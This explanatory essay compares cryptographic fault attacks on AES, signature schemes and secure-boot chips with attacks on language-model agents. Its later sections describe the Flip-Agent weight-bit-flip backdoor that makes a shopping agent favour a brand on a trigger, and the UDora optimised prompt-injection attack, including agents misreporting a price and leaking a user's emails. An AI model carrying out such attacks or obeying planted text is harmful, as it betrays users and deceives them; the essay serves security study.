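In DEFAULT, flipping the second-to-last bit of the state produces an average of 26.75 useful differences over three rounds, the most for any bit, while flipping the last bit produces 16.875, the fewest. For faults in the eighth-to-last round, however, the last bit is the better choice because it led to a single route in 999 of 1,000 simulations, which the other bit could not do reliably. Shin and colleagues chose the bit that required the fewest faults in total, including those wasted when the software found more than one route.

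Their method stops working one round further back. In the ninth-to-last round, none of twelve simulations produced a route. They ran only twelve because each took about 24 hours, whereas a simulation for the next round took about ten seconds.

### Why the attacker can plan ahead

Attackers can make all these calculations before they touch a device, because the cipher is public and does not change. NIST (2023) revised the AES standard without making technical changes to the algorithm. Attackers don't need the secret key to predict how far a fault will spread, because a wrong byte at the start of round 8 becomes four wrong bytes and then sixteen for every key and every message.

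Shin and colleagues argue that simulation is enough to test an attack of this kind. Once the fault model is fixed, the cipher's design determines the rest, so a program that applies the same fault produces the same faulty output as the device. This is true mathematically, but only an experiment can show whether a real laser or voltage pulse causes the assumed fault. Researchers who insert errors into reasoning traces also vary the position, but they have no comparable rules for predicting the effect.

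The attacker chooses round 8 because a fault there reveals information about the key, even though it gives no control over the output. The byte's new value is random, and almost any other wrong value would work as well. Someone steering an agent instead has to choose where to intervene based on how it will affect the result.

Besides planning the fault, the attacker needs a correct output to compare with the faulty one, although some later attacks need only faulty outputs. A device that adds fresh randomness to each encryption can prevent the attacker from getting a matching correct output.

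## What randomness does to fault attacks on ciphers and signatures

Randomness can enter a fault attack through the fault itself, as in the attacks on AES that replace a byte with a random value, or through the computation, if the device draws a fresh random number for every run. Only randomness in the computation prevents the attacker from getting a correct output of the same computation to compare with the faulty one.

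### Signing the same message twice

EdDSA, a signature scheme that many internet protocols use, is a descendant of the Schnorr protocol, in which a card proves that it knows a secret by answering a challenge. An EdDSA signer computes the challenge instead of waiting for one. To sign a message M with a secret number a, the signer takes a second secret number r and computes from it a value R that doesn't reveal it. Hashing R, the public key and M gives the challenge h. The last step is

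S = r + h·a mod ℓ,

where ℓ is a large public number. The signature consists of R and S.

Since r hides a, the signer must never use the same r with two different challenges. Take ℓ = 23, a = 7 and r = 5. A challenge of 4 gives S = 5 + 28 = 33, which leaves 10 after division by 23. A challenge of 9 gives S = 5 + 63 = 68, which leaves 22. The remainders differ by 12 and the challenges by 5, so 5a must leave 12 after division by 23, and the only value of a below 23 that fits is 7.

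A faulty random number generator can cause this repetition. Aranha, Orlandi and colleagues recount in *Security of Hedged Fiat–Shamir Signatures under Fault Attacks* that several real implementations were vulnerable to this, which led cryptographers to propose schemes that need no generator when signing. EdDSA computes r by hashing the message together with part of the secret key. Different messages then get different values of r, but signing the same message again produces the same r and the same signature.

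That gives an attacker a pair of signatures, one correct and one faulty. The attacker has the device sign M twice and disturbs the second run after it has computed r. If the fault corrupts R, the hash produces a different challenge. The device outputs the corrupted R as part of the signature, so the attacker can compute the new challenge and subtract as in the example. Kudelski Security's *How to defeat Ed25519 and EdDSA using faults* (2017) describes recovering the secret from one valid and one faulty signature.

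*Attacking Deterministic Signature Schemes using Fault Attacks* (Poddebniak, Somorovsky and colleagues, 2017) describes attack scenarios based on Rowhammer, which lets a program flip bits in memory it has no permission to access. It also finds that TLS, SSH and IPsec are not vulnerable to the attack, although all three use EdDSA. According to a draft from the internet research body IRTF, such protocols add a random number to the message before signing it. The signature scheme is still deterministic, but an attacker can't easily get it to sign the same thing twice.

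### Putting some randomness back

If the signer picks a fresh r every time, each new signature gives the attacker one more equation and one more unknown. A hundred signatures give a hundred equations in 101 unknowns, so subtraction no longer works. But the signer then depends on the random number generator again.

Hedged signatures are a compromise in which the signer computes r by hashing the secret key, the message and a fresh random value. If the random number generator works, two signatures on the same message use different values of r. If it fails completely, the scheme just becomes deterministic.

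Aranha and colleagues studied attackers who can flip or fix one bit during each signature. They considered eleven places where the bit might be, and let the attacker control the fresh random value almost completely, provided that no pair of message and random value repeats. Hedged Schnorr signatures withstand faults in six of these places. The messaging app Signal uses one such scheme, XEdDSA. The researchers found attacks for the other five places, but hedged schemes were never more vulnerable than deterministic ones.

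In one of those attacks, the attacker forces a bit of the secret key to 0 just as the device computes S. If the signature is still valid, the bit was already 0; otherwise it was 1. Repeating this for each bit reveals the whole key in a few hundred runs. The attacker doesn't need two signatures with the same r, because anyone can check a signature with the public key.

Another attack forces the first bit of r to 0. Every signature still has its own r, but all the values lie in the lower part of the range, which a statistical method can use to find the key. For a version of the scheme with 192-bit numbers, the best method that Aranha and colleagues cite needs 2^29.6 signatures, or about 800 million, and around 2^59 steps of computation. Against a deterministic scheme, an attacker who changes one bit of r can find the key from two signatures.

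### The choice in a new standard

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* specifies ML-DSA, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In the default, hedged version, the signer uses 32 fresh random bytes for each signature. A signer with no source of randomness may use 32 zero bytes instead, which makes the signature deterministic. NIST advises against this when fault attacks or similar physical attacks are a concern and the device has no other protection. It adds that even a weak random number generator may be preferable. In the internet draft *Security Considerations for ML-DSA*, Connolly (2026) goes further and sees no reason ever to prefer the deterministic version.

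In *Correction Fault Attacks on Randomized CRYSTALS-Dilithium*, Krahmer, Pessl and colleagues show how much hedging helps protect Dilithium, the scheme from which NIST derived ML-DSA. An earlier attack on the deterministic version needs one faulty signature and a correct one for the same message, and a random fault is enough during up to 65% of the signing time. Krahmer and her colleagues attacked the smallest parameter set of the hedged version with 1,024 faulty signatures by one method and 512 by another, and each signature required a precisely aimed fault.

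The method with 1,024 signatures makes the device skip an addition. A Dilithium signature contains a list of numbers, each the sum of a random number and a small amount that depends on the key. Skipping one addition can leave out one of these amounts, so the signature fails verification. The attacker then adds possible amounts to the faulty number until the signature passes. In the smallest version of Dilithium, the amount lies between −78 and 78, so there are at most 157 to try. The one that works gives a linear equation in 256 of the secret numbers. Solving for all 256 takes 256 equations, each from a different signature, and the secret has four such groups, so the attack needs 1,024 signatures.

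The other method disturbs the computation of a public part of the key, which designers might leave unprotected because it isn't secret. The researchers tested the methods with simulated faults and with clock glitches on a microcontroller.

But hedging doesn't always force the attacker to collect hundreds of signatures. *A Single-Trace Fault Injection Attack on Hedged Module Lattice Digital Signature Algorithm* (Jendral, Preuß Mattsson and Dubrova, 2024) presents an attack on hedged ML-DSA that uses a single run. An attacker can also target the randomness itself. *When Randomness Isn't Random* (Kelassery Valsaraj, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that corrupts the pointer to the program's random seed.

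### Random padding in RSA

With RSA, an attacker can factor the public number N from a single faulty signature and the exact padded message. The PSS padding scheme prevents this by mixing a random number into the padded message, so the attacker can't work out the padded message from the message alone. The verifier recovers the random number by undoing a valid signature, but undoing a faulty one doesn't give back the padded message. A correct signature on the same message doesn't help either, because it almost certainly contains a different random number.

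Coron and Mandal proved in *PSS is Secure against Random Fault Attacks* that PSS resists this attack if inverting RSA is hard and the hash functions behave like random functions. Other ways of adding randomness are less effective. If the signer sends the random number along with the signature, the attacker can rebuild the padded message and proceed as before. If the number is short, the attacker can try every possible value.

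Partly random padding formats can fail even when the random part is too long to guess. ISO 9796-2 defines a padding format in which much of the padded message is fixed or known, and payment cards use it with some randomness added. Coron and Mandal describe an attack on this format that factors a 2,048-bit N from one faulty signature, as long as the random part is shorter than about 160 bits. The attack uses a method for finding small unknown values in an equation.

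The proof for PSS also assumes that the fault is random, meaning that the wrong half of the signature is equally likely to take any value. A non-random fault can defeat any padding. In the earlier example with N = 11 × 13 = 143, the half modulo 11 was 3 and the half modulo 13 was 9. If a fault sets the second half to 0, the device computes 78 × 3 = 234, which is 91 modulo 143. The greatest common divisor of 91 and 143 is 13, so the attacker learns a secret prime without knowing anything about the message.

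Coron and Mandal show that an attacker with enough faulty signatures can find the prime even if only the first few bits of the wrong half are 0 each time. They still considered random faults a reasonable assumption, because many chips encrypt the data on their internal connections, so a disturbed value would look random after decryption. Three years later, other cryptographers found non-random faults that work against PSS in a common implementation of RSA. In *Making RSA–PSS Provably Secure against Non-random Faults*, Barthe, Dupressoir and colleagues recount this finding and prove that an additional countermeasure protects against a large class of such faults.

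An attacker can therefore often use a completely random error when the computation is deterministic, but benefits from an error that favours some values over others when the computation is random.

### Faulty ciphertexts without a correct one

Encryption can include fresh randomness too, for example by combining each message with a new random value before it enters the cipher. The attacker can then no longer encrypt the same message twice, which some designers thought might be enough to stop fault attacks. *Fault Attacks on AES with Faulty Ciphertexts Only* (Fuhr, Jaulmes and colleagues, 2013) describes attacks on AES in which the attacker sees only faulty ciphertexts and neither knows nor chooses the messages. This approach is called statistical fault analysis, and it requires a biased fault.

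The earlier example with Lilliput's four-bit table shows how it works. The key is again 6, but the fault now forces the last bit of the table's input to 0, so the input is always even. The messages are all different, and the attacker doesn't know them.

Suppose the first three faulty outputs are 4, 15 and 1. The attacker tries each of the sixteen keys, works back to the table's input and rejects any key that gives an odd number. The first output leaves eight keys, the second leaves four, and the third leaves only key 6, which gives inputs of 6, 4 and 2. Key 3, for example, fails at the second output because it gives an input of 15.

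AES works with bytes, and over many different messages each byte of the state takes all 256 values about equally often. A biased fault disturbs this even spread. For each guess k at part of the key, the attacker undoes the last steps of the cipher on all N faulty ciphertexts and counts how often each value v appears in the disturbed byte. A common measure of unevenness is

D(k) = Σ (n_v / N − 1/256)²,

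where n_v is the count for the value v and the sum runs over all 256 values. The right key should give the largest total, because a wrong one scrambles the values and makes their spread more even.

The position of the fault also matters. If it strikes at the start of round 10, the attacker guesses a single key byte. A wrong guess relabels the values without changing how unevenly they occur, so D is the same for all 256 guesses, and the attacker has to know which values the fault favours, as in the Lilliput example. If the fault strikes one round earlier, column mixing combines four bytes, and a wrong guess scrambles the values instead of just relabelling them. The attacker then has to try 2^32 combinations of four key bytes, and do this four times to get the whole key.

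The number of ciphertexts needed depends on the bias. The following calculation is idealised, and an attacker would usually need more. Suppose the fault always sets one known bit to 0 just before the column mixing in round 9. When the attacker undoes the last steps with the right four key bytes, that bit is the same for every ciphertext, though it may always be 1 because of an unknown byte from the previous round key. A wrong guess gives the same bit for all of 40 ciphertexts with probability 2 / 2^40, so there will probably be no false match among the 2^32 guesses. Using 40 faulty ciphertexts for each of the four groups of key bytes takes 160 in total, compared with eight for the differential attack that uses correct outputs and random byte faults in the same round.

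### Computing twice and comparing

Both kinds of attack on AES rely on the device releasing faulty outputs. The common defence is redundancy, in which the device computes twice and compares the results. If they differ, it withholds the output or replaces it with random data.

To get a faulty output past this check, the attacker has to cause the same fault in both computations. Patranabis, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *A Biased Fault Attack on the Time Redundancy Countermeasure for AES*, calculate how often this happens. If the possible faults occur with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent faults match with probability

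p₁² + p₂² + … .

A fault that flips one bit of a known byte has eight possible forms. If they are equally likely, two such faults match with probability 1/8. The probability falls to 1/128 if the fault can strike any of the sixteen bytes, and to 1/1,120 if it also flips four bits instead of one. Bias makes a match more likely. If one of the eight single-bit flips happens half the time and the other seven share the rest equally, the probability of a match is 2/7.

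Patranabis and colleagues produced biased faults by adjusting the frequency of a clock signal on a programmable chip. At 125.4 MHz, most faults flipped a single bit, but at 127.2 MHz nearly every run had errors in several bytes. An attacker who finds the right frequency can get enough matching faults past the redundancy check to apply the statistical analysis. Redundancy still makes the attack harder, because the attacker must cause two faults in each run and can't use the runs in which they differ.

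### Faults that change nothing

A more damaging attack needs only one fault per run and uses only correct outputs. In *SIFA*, Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues (2018) named it the statistical ineffective fault attack because it uses the runs in which the fault had no effect.

In the Lilliput example, the attack still works if the device computes everything twice and the fault hits only one of the two computations. If the table's input is odd, the fault changes it, the results differ and the device withholds the output. If the input is even, forcing its last bit to 0 changes nothing, so the results agree and the device releases a correct output. The attacker therefore still receives only outputs that come from even inputs, and can find the key with the same test as before.

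The comparison has stopped every faulty output from leaving the device. But by withholding some outputs and releasing others, the device has sorted them by a secret intermediate value. A third or fourth computation wouldn't help, because all the results agree whenever the fault changes nothing. Dobraunig and colleagues therefore include "any degree of redundancy" among the defences their attack defeats.

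The attack fails if the fault is equally likely to have no effect on every value. A fault that replaces a byte with a completely random one has a 1 in 256 chance of leaving any byte unchanged, so the released outputs show no bias. A fault that flips a bit of the state always changes the state, so the device releases nothing. But if the fault flips a bit inside the circuit that computes the substitution table, and that bit enters an AND operation, the flip has no effect when the other input is 0. Whether the device releases the output then depends on a secret bit.

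For AES, TU Graz's *Demo* shows a fault in one table lookup of round 9. The attacker guesses the relevant bytes of the last round key, works back to the byte the fault targeted, and looks for the guess that makes that byte's values most unevenly distributed.

With the idealised fault that sets one bit to 0, the comparison roughly doubles the number of runs the attacker needs. The bit is already 0 in half of all runs, so getting 40 usable outputs takes about 80 runs instead of 40. The number rises quickly if the fault often misses, because the device releases the correct outputs from those runs too. If half the faults miss, the bit is 0 in only two thirds of the released outputs. By a rough calculation, the attacker then needs about 500 outputs, from some 650 runs, to find the same four key bytes.

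Clavier proposed an attack using ineffective faults in 2007, but it required exact control over the fault. The statistical version works with much less precise faults and little knowledge of the device's design. *Protecting against Statistical Ineffective Fault Attacks* describes several ways to design a circuit that resists the attack, and notes that the usual combined defences against fault attacks and power measurements typically don't stop it. Changing the key often should also help, since the attacker has to collect all the outputs under one key.

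Randomness can remove the exact comparison that differential fault analysis depends on. Statistical methods can sometimes replace it, though they generally need more runs. They work because the attacker still has a reliable standard to compare against. For a signature, this may be the public verification rule, and for AES it is the even spread of values that the cipher produces under any key. With text sampled from a language model, however, an experimenter usually has to collect many undisturbed runs to estimate what they look like.

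## Hardware faults that change what a system does

A fault can also make a device do something it would not normally do, such as accept a wrong PIN or start a program without a valid signature. The attacker only needs to change one decision and, unlike in DFA, does not have to calculate a key afterwards. Faults in the computers that run language models can likewise change what the models write and which tools they use.

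### How a wrong PIN can pass

A processor runs a program's instructions in order unless a jump instruction sends it elsewhere. Suppose a PIN check has three steps. The first compares the entered PIN with the stored one, the second jumps to the rejection code if they differ, and the third unlocks the device. A wrong PIN normally triggers the jump, so the processor never reaches the third step. If a fault makes the processor skip the jump, it unlocks the device even though the comparison was correct.

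Fang, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software Under Fault Attacks* that a fault can change the bits of an instruction while the processor is fetching it, so that the processor treats it as an instruction to do nothing. Their software searches programs for places where this would be dangerous. An earlier method assumed that the fault reverses the result of a comparison, so it missed some errors. For example, if a program should run only one of two blocks of code, skipping the jump at the end of the first block makes the processor run both.

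The effect also depends on the order of the instructions. If the rejection code had come straight after the comparison, with a jump to the unlocking code, the same fault would only have made the system reject a correct PIN.

### The RP2350 challenge

In August 2024 Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a small processor with built-in defences against fault attacks. Its secure boot feature checks a program's digital signature before running it. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret value from the chip's memory, and doubled the prize when nobody had claimed it by the deadline. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes the four valid entries the company had received by the end of the year.

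Two of them bypassed the signature check with a single fault. Marius Muench disturbed the supply voltage while the chip handled a restart command. The chip skipped an instruction and restarted in a mode meant only for software that had already passed the check, so it ran Muench's code without checking it. The code that received the command was protected against faults, but the code that carried it out did not check that the command was valid. The compiler had also happened to order the instructions in a way that made the skip dangerous.

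In Kévin Courdesses's attack, a laser pulse just before the signature check made the chip examine a different program from the one it was about to run. If the examined program has a valid signature, the check passes and the chip runs the other, unsigned program.

Neither attack revealed the private signing key, which isn't on the chip. The attacker's program could read the secret value directly from memory. The attacker also didn't need a correct output to compare with, because if the program ran, the fault had worked. But such a fault has to cause a particular error. A random wrong value, which is enough for many DFA attacks, would probably leave the check in place or crash the chip.

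Raspberry Pi's RP2350 chip inserts random delays, which make it harder to time a fault to hit a particular instruction. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi commissioned to examine the chip, found that an attacker could learn about these delays from physical measurements. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated both its glitch detectors and the cost of a laser attack. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes five attacks that break the chip's secure boot.

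Manufacturers often build the first boot code into the chip, where they can't update it. The discoverer of a voltage attack on Microsoft's Xbox One console therefore calls the attack unpatchable, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026).

### A changed number in a language model

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them. The computer loads them into memory and uses the same copy for every token until someone reloads the model. A flipped bit in a weight therefore persists and can affect every later run, whereas a skipped instruction is a momentary fault.

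The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. Computers usually store a weight in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. In float16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.2 changes it by about 0.0001, but flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about 13,000. In bfloat16, which has more exponent bits, the same exponent flip gives about 7 × 10^37.

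### Which random errors spread

Most single errors have no visible effect. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the values a graphics processor was working on while it ran a model. One flip caused a failure in roughly 15% to 30% of runs, depending on the model, and eight flips caused failures in more than 75%. Many of the failures were crashes, nearly always because the program tried to use an invalid memory address. The rest were silent errors, in which the program finished normally but gave a wrong output. Flips in the top exponent bit caused silent errors in up to 24% of trials, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits.

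Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single-bit faults into three models on thirteen tasks. They used greedy decoding, so they could compare faulty runs with correct ones, as in DFA. The faults lowered average accuracy by at most about five percentage points on any task.

Errors in the early and middle layers of the models tended to die out, because later layers rescaled the values and combined them with undisturbed ones. Errors in the last three or four layers passed through fewer later layers, so they were less likely to die out. Chai and colleagues found instead that the first layers were among the most vulnerable in several models. Which layers are most vulnerable probably depends on the model and the kind of fault.

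The timing of a fault also mattered. In the multiple-choice tasks, the first token the model wrote usually settled the answer, so later faults made almost no difference. In longer answers, early errors were harder to recover from than late ones. For one maths problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed close to 100% at most positions but fell by up to 10% at two. They suspect that the sensitive tokens were ones such as numbers in a calculation, and they leave predicting them to future work. Switching off sampling makes two runs comparable, but it doesn't give an attacker rules for predicting how a fault will spread, like those that exist for a wrong byte in AES.

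An error in a single calculation can affect later tokens only if it changes the token being written or the values in the cache, but a changed weight disturbs every later step directly. In a set of programming tasks, average accuracy was 42.4% without faults, 40.2% when a temporary calculation error occurred while the model was processing the prompt, and 38.2% when the fault changed a weight.

One defence that Huang and colleagues tested resembles the redundancy used in AES. The program computes the first token twice and restarts if the results differ. This caught 82% of the harmful calculation errors and delayed the first token by about 3%. It would probably miss a changed weight, just as computing an RSA signature twice misses a corrupted key. It suits greedy decoding best, since two sampled tokens can differ without any fault.

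The kind of error in the text changes as more weight bits flip. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, tested three reasoning models on competition mathematics. At low error rates, most wrong answers were fluent but contained faulty logic, such as contradictions or loops. At higher rates, the models began to mix languages or stop early, and at the highest they produced mostly meaningless tokens. The change was more abrupt when models wrote code. Faulty logic was the main problem up to a rate of one flipped bit in a billion, but above that all the failures were meaningless tokens. In a model with eight billion 16-bit weights, that rate means about 128 flipped bits.

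### Random faults in agents

An agent may have a chance to correct an error before it finishes its task. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran agents 6,814 times, using three models. In more than 4,300 of these runs, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight. They chose two because the memory protection in modern graphics processors can correct a single flipped bit.

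One of the tests was AgentDojo, in which agents use tools over several steps and encounter prompt injections. Some faults made the model repeat a single token until it reached its length limit, and no agent recovered from this. Malformed tool calls were less serious. Agents still completed the task in about a quarter of these cases with two of the models, but in only 3% with the third. They recovered by retrying an action that had had no effect or by correcting a call that didn't fit the tool's required format.

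Malformed calls were especially common with one model, which made them in 61% of its runs with faults. Rubey and colleagues give no figure for its runs without faults, so many of these errors may have been unrelated to the faults. The model completed slightly more tasks with faults than without them.

Rubey and colleagues did most of their work with another of the three models, Qwen3.6-27B. In a separate test with smart-home commands, faults reduced its accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4% and increased the average length of its output by half. Across all the tests with Qwen3.6-27B, runs with endless repetition accounted for 96% of the additional text. Such repetition is easy to detect, but in a few runs the model wrote fluently and produced a valid but wrong action. In one, it misinterpreted a number, and in another, it changed a transaction without justification.

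Random faults changed the average success rate of prompt injection in AgentDojo by no more than 1.6 percentage points for any model. Rubey and colleagues then reran the whole test with one fault that had led to a successful injection. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in the tasks based on the workplace messaging service Slack. The agent completed its ordinary tasks about as often as before. Because the researchers selected this fault for its effect, the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

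They also tested whether agents would take harmful actions in situations that tempted them to. With one model, the rate rose from 33% to 42% under random faults, but with the other two it fell slightly. The rates without faults are all multiples of one eighteenth, so they may come from as few as 18 runs per model. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Flip-Agent and chosen bits

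An attacker who can choose which bits to flip may have much more control. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Flip-Agent, an attack that changes an agent's behaviour when a particular word or phrase, called a trigger, appears. For example, a shopping agent might recommend one brand whenever a user asks for sneakers. The attack is meant to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged when the trigger is absent.

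Wang and colleagues assume the attacker knows all the model's weights and how the agent works, and can flip chosen bits in the model's memory. The attacker can't directly change the user's request or the material the agent processes along the way. In the main experiments, the attack flipped up to 50 bits in models with tens of billions of bits.

The researchers tested six models in each of three settings. In two, the attack changed which vendor a shopping agent recommended, with the trigger either in the user's request or in material from an earlier step. In the third, it changed which tool the agent used but was supposed to leave the final answer unchanged, so that the user would see nothing unusual.

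| What the attack changed | Where the trigger appeared | Attack success rate | Final output preserved when it should be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | User's request | 93–99% | 90–100% |
| Recommendation | Material from an earlier step | 22–94% | 75–95% |
| Choice of tool | Input to an intermediate step | 67–100% | 90–98% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower success rates in the second setting to the length of the material, which can be more than seven times as long as the user's request, because longer text weakens the trigger's influence. The lowest rate, 22%, was for a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, but one model is too little evidence that reasoning offers protection.

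These experiments measured the effect of changed weights, and Wang and colleagues report no physical attack on the memory. *TFL* (2026), which presents another attack on language models, describes using Rowhammer on a test machine to flip bits in the weights. To carry out Flip-Agent, an attacker would need similar access to the memory of the computer running the model, as well as knowledge of the weights.

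Wang and colleagues also tried protecting 100 of the bits that their attack ranked as most important. When the trigger was in the user's request, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Many other combinations of bits must therefore work almost as well.

Even so, the choice of bits seems to matter much more than in the attack on RSA, where almost any error in one half of the computation reveals the key. Most random faults in Rubey and colleagues' tests were useless to an attacker. But a successful change to the weights can steer the agent every time the trigger appears, until somebody reloads the model.

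These experiments disturb the hardware or simulate a fault in it, without anyone editing the prompt or reasoning trace. The computer does its usual arithmetic with a wrong number, and the model produces different text or takes a different action. Any wrong token becomes part of the input for later steps and would stay there even if someone repaired the faulty weight. Researchers can therefore study how a model responds to errors in its reasoning by changing the text alone.

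## An attack that optimises against an edited reasoning trace

Most attackers can't edit an agent's reasoning trace directly and can only change what the agent reads. *UDora* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025) describes an attack that works within this limit. The attacker edits a copy of the agent's reasoning so that it points to the wrong action, then searches for text that, when the agent reads it, will make the agent write similar reasoning itself.

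UDora is probably the closest published counterpart to DFA among attacks on language models, because the attacker picks particular points in an intermediate stage of the computation. But the attacker uses the edit only to plan the attack and never inserts it into the running agent.

### Using the agent's own reasoning as the target

UDora builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack from 2023. GCG adds a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request and adjusts them until the model is likely to begin its answer with a set phrase of agreement. A chatbot that begins by agreeing often goes on to comply.

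This works less well on agents, which usually reason before they act. How they reason depends on the model, its instructions and the task, so an agent is unlikely to write a set phrase that skips the reasoning. Zhang and his co-authors therefore take the target from the agent's own reasoning.

The attacker first runs the agent with some planted text and records its reasoning trace. The attacker then finds the places in the trace where the name of the target, such as a tool or a product, would fit best according to the model's predictions, and replaces the words there with the name in a copy of the trace. A program adjusts the planted text to make the model more likely to write the name at those places. This also changes the rest of the reasoning, so the attacker records a new trace and repeats the process until the agent takes the intended action.

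In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a colleague is free on a certain afternoon, and the calendar entry contains a planted request to deposit money. At first the agent ignores the request, noting that it has nothing to do with the calendar. The attacker's edited copy of this reasoning has the deposit tool's name in three places, one of which makes the sentence nonsensical. The agent never writes that sentence, but it eventually writes that it should make sure the calendar entry is not a deposit request, and calls the deposit tool to check.

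In another example, a user wants laundry bags for less than $50, and the attacker's product costs more than $22,000. The agent eventually wrote that this product cost $15.99, the price of similar bags in the same search results, and selected it. In both cases, the edited trace guided the attacker's optimisation, and the model generated its own justification for the action.

### A fault that exists only in a copy

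A DFA attacker causes a real fault and calculates the key from its effects, whereas a UDora attacker starts from a hypothetical disturbed trace and searches for an input that would produce something like it. The attack changes only what the running agent reads, such as an email or a product title. Zhang and colleagues did not test what the model would do if someone actually inserted the name into its trace, and it might well recover.

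An attacker using UDora also sees far more of the intermediate stage than a DFA attacker, who has to infer a hidden state. The UDora attacker reads the whole trace before editing it, along with the probabilities of tokens the model could have written instead.

The two attacks also differ in how the attacker chooses where to intervene. A DFA attacker can pick round 8 of AES in advance because of how an error spreads from there. An attacker using UDora picks the places where the target's name is already closest to appearing, and has to find them again whenever the planted text changes. The DFA attacker can also use almost any wrong byte, whereas the UDora attacker has to insert the name of one particular tool or product.

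Finally, the attacker does not need to compare a correct output with a faulty one. The attacker edits a copy of the undisturbed trace, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool.

### What the attacker needs to see

In their main tests, Zhang and his co-authors assume that the attacker has complete access to the model, including its weights. If an agent runs on an open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model, run the search on a private copy and plant only the finished text, all without access to the victim's computer. The attacker would probably also need to reproduce the agent's instructions and the user's task fairly closely, since the reasoning depends on them.

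A closed model can be vulnerable if its provider returns token probabilities along with the text. The researchers used these probabilities to attack an email assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which sent an outsider the contents of its user's recent emails despite instructions to protect the user's privacy. They also found that text optimised on an open model could work on Perplexity's web search agent. They give examples of both attacks but no success rates, and they acknowledge that the method may fail when a provider returns only the text.

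The attacker collects each trace by greedy decoding, which removes most of the randomness, so any change in the reasoning comes from the change in the planted text. A DFA attacker benefits similarly when a device uses a deterministic signature scheme.

### What the headline figures count

Zhang and colleagues tested UDora on three sets of tasks. InjecAgent plants instructions in the result of a tool call, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and AgentHarm consists of harmful requests from the user. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-weight model Meta released in 2024. In the sequential mode, the attacker inserts the target's name in one place at a time, adding the next once the model writes the name in the earlier ones. In the joint mode, the attacker inserts it in all the chosen places at once.

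| Tasks | Fixed opening (GCG) | UDora, sequential | UDora, joint | UDora, any setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InjecAgent | 77% | 93% | 81% | 99% |
| WebShop | 15% | 56.75% | 33.25% | 61.75% |
| AgentHarm | 60.8% | 86.9% | 89.2% | 97.7% |

The last column contains the paper's headline figures, which count a case as a success if any setting worked. There were two modes and between one and four insertion places, so a case could have up to eight chances. GCG apparently had only one. Two independent attempts, each with a 77% success rate, would succeed at least once in about 95% of cases. Attempts on the same case are unlikely to be independent, but some of the difference between 77% and 99% probably comes from the extra attempts.

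Even the single-mode figures come from whichever number of insertion places worked best. The 93% for InjecAgent combines two settings, with four places for directly harmful actions (90%) and one for stealing data (96%). The best single setting reached 92%, still well above GCG's 77%, but the joint mode's 81% is only slightly above GCG's result.

For InjecAgent, the researchers kept 100 cases in which the planted instruction had failed without optimised text, and counted an attack as successful once the agent decided to use the attacker's tool. The 99% is therefore not the share of all planted instructions that would lead to harm.

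The headline figure for WebShop corresponds to 37 of only 60 cases. The attack succeeded in 13 of 15 cases when the attacker's product had the wrong attributes, such as the wrong brand, but in only 2 of 15 when it was both the wrong kind of product and absurdly expensive. Llama seems to have been harder to steer when the action conflicted more obviously with the request.

In AgentHarm the attacker is the user, so its results are weak evidence about text planted by outsiders. The test has 176 cases based on 44 requests, and Llama complied in 39.8% of the cases without an attack. A fixed template from earlier work raised this to 80.7%, not far below the rate for either of UDora's single modes.

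Results for the other model, Mistral's Ministral 8B, were less consistent. On WebShop, UDora's joint mode had a lower success rate than GCG, 46.75% against 51.75%. On AgentHarm, GCG already succeeded in 99.4% of cases, which left almost no room for improvement. Ministral often called the requested tool without writing any reasoning first, even when its instructions asked for some, so GCG's approach of targeting a fixed opening worked well on it.

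### How many places, and which ones

Using more insertion places made little difference on average. These are the success rates with Llama for each number of places.

| Places | InjecAgent, sequential | InjecAgent, joint | AgentHarm, sequential | AgentHarm, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92% | 81% | 85.2% | 80.7% |
| 2 | 91% | 75% | 86.9% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 89% | 81% | 84.1% | 87.5% |
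| 4 | 88% | 75% | 83.5% | 89.2% |

Only the joint mode on AgentHarm improved steadily, by about 15 cases out of 176. On InjecAgent, a difference of six percentage points is six cases and could easily be due to chance.

The number of places did affect which cases succeeded. In the joint mode on InjecAgent, the attack succeeded in at most 81% of cases with any single number of places, but 96% of cases succeeded with at least one. Two settings that each succeed in 81 of 100 cases must share at least 62 successes, so Zhang and colleagues can't be quite right that the successes overlapped little. But the attack often failed on a case with one number of places and succeeded with another, which suggests that the search sometimes gets stuck and that a new starting point can help.

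The choice of place seems to matter more than the number. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of choosing the place in a related attack on a shopping agent. The attack succeeded in 74% of cases with the best-fitting place, 55% with a random one and 49% with a fixed opening. However, the paper's main results for the same agent and model are higher, at 93% and 95%, so the comparison must have used different conditions, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

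### When the agent samples

The invoice example from the beginning shows why greedy decoding matters for these figures. In that example, "Check" had a probability of 0.6 and "Pay" 0.4. Suppose an attacker rewords the invoice and the two probabilities swap. Greedy decoding now produces "Pay" every time instead of never, so the measured success rate goes from 0% to 100%. With sampling, the share of notes that begin with "Pay" rises only from 40% to 60%.

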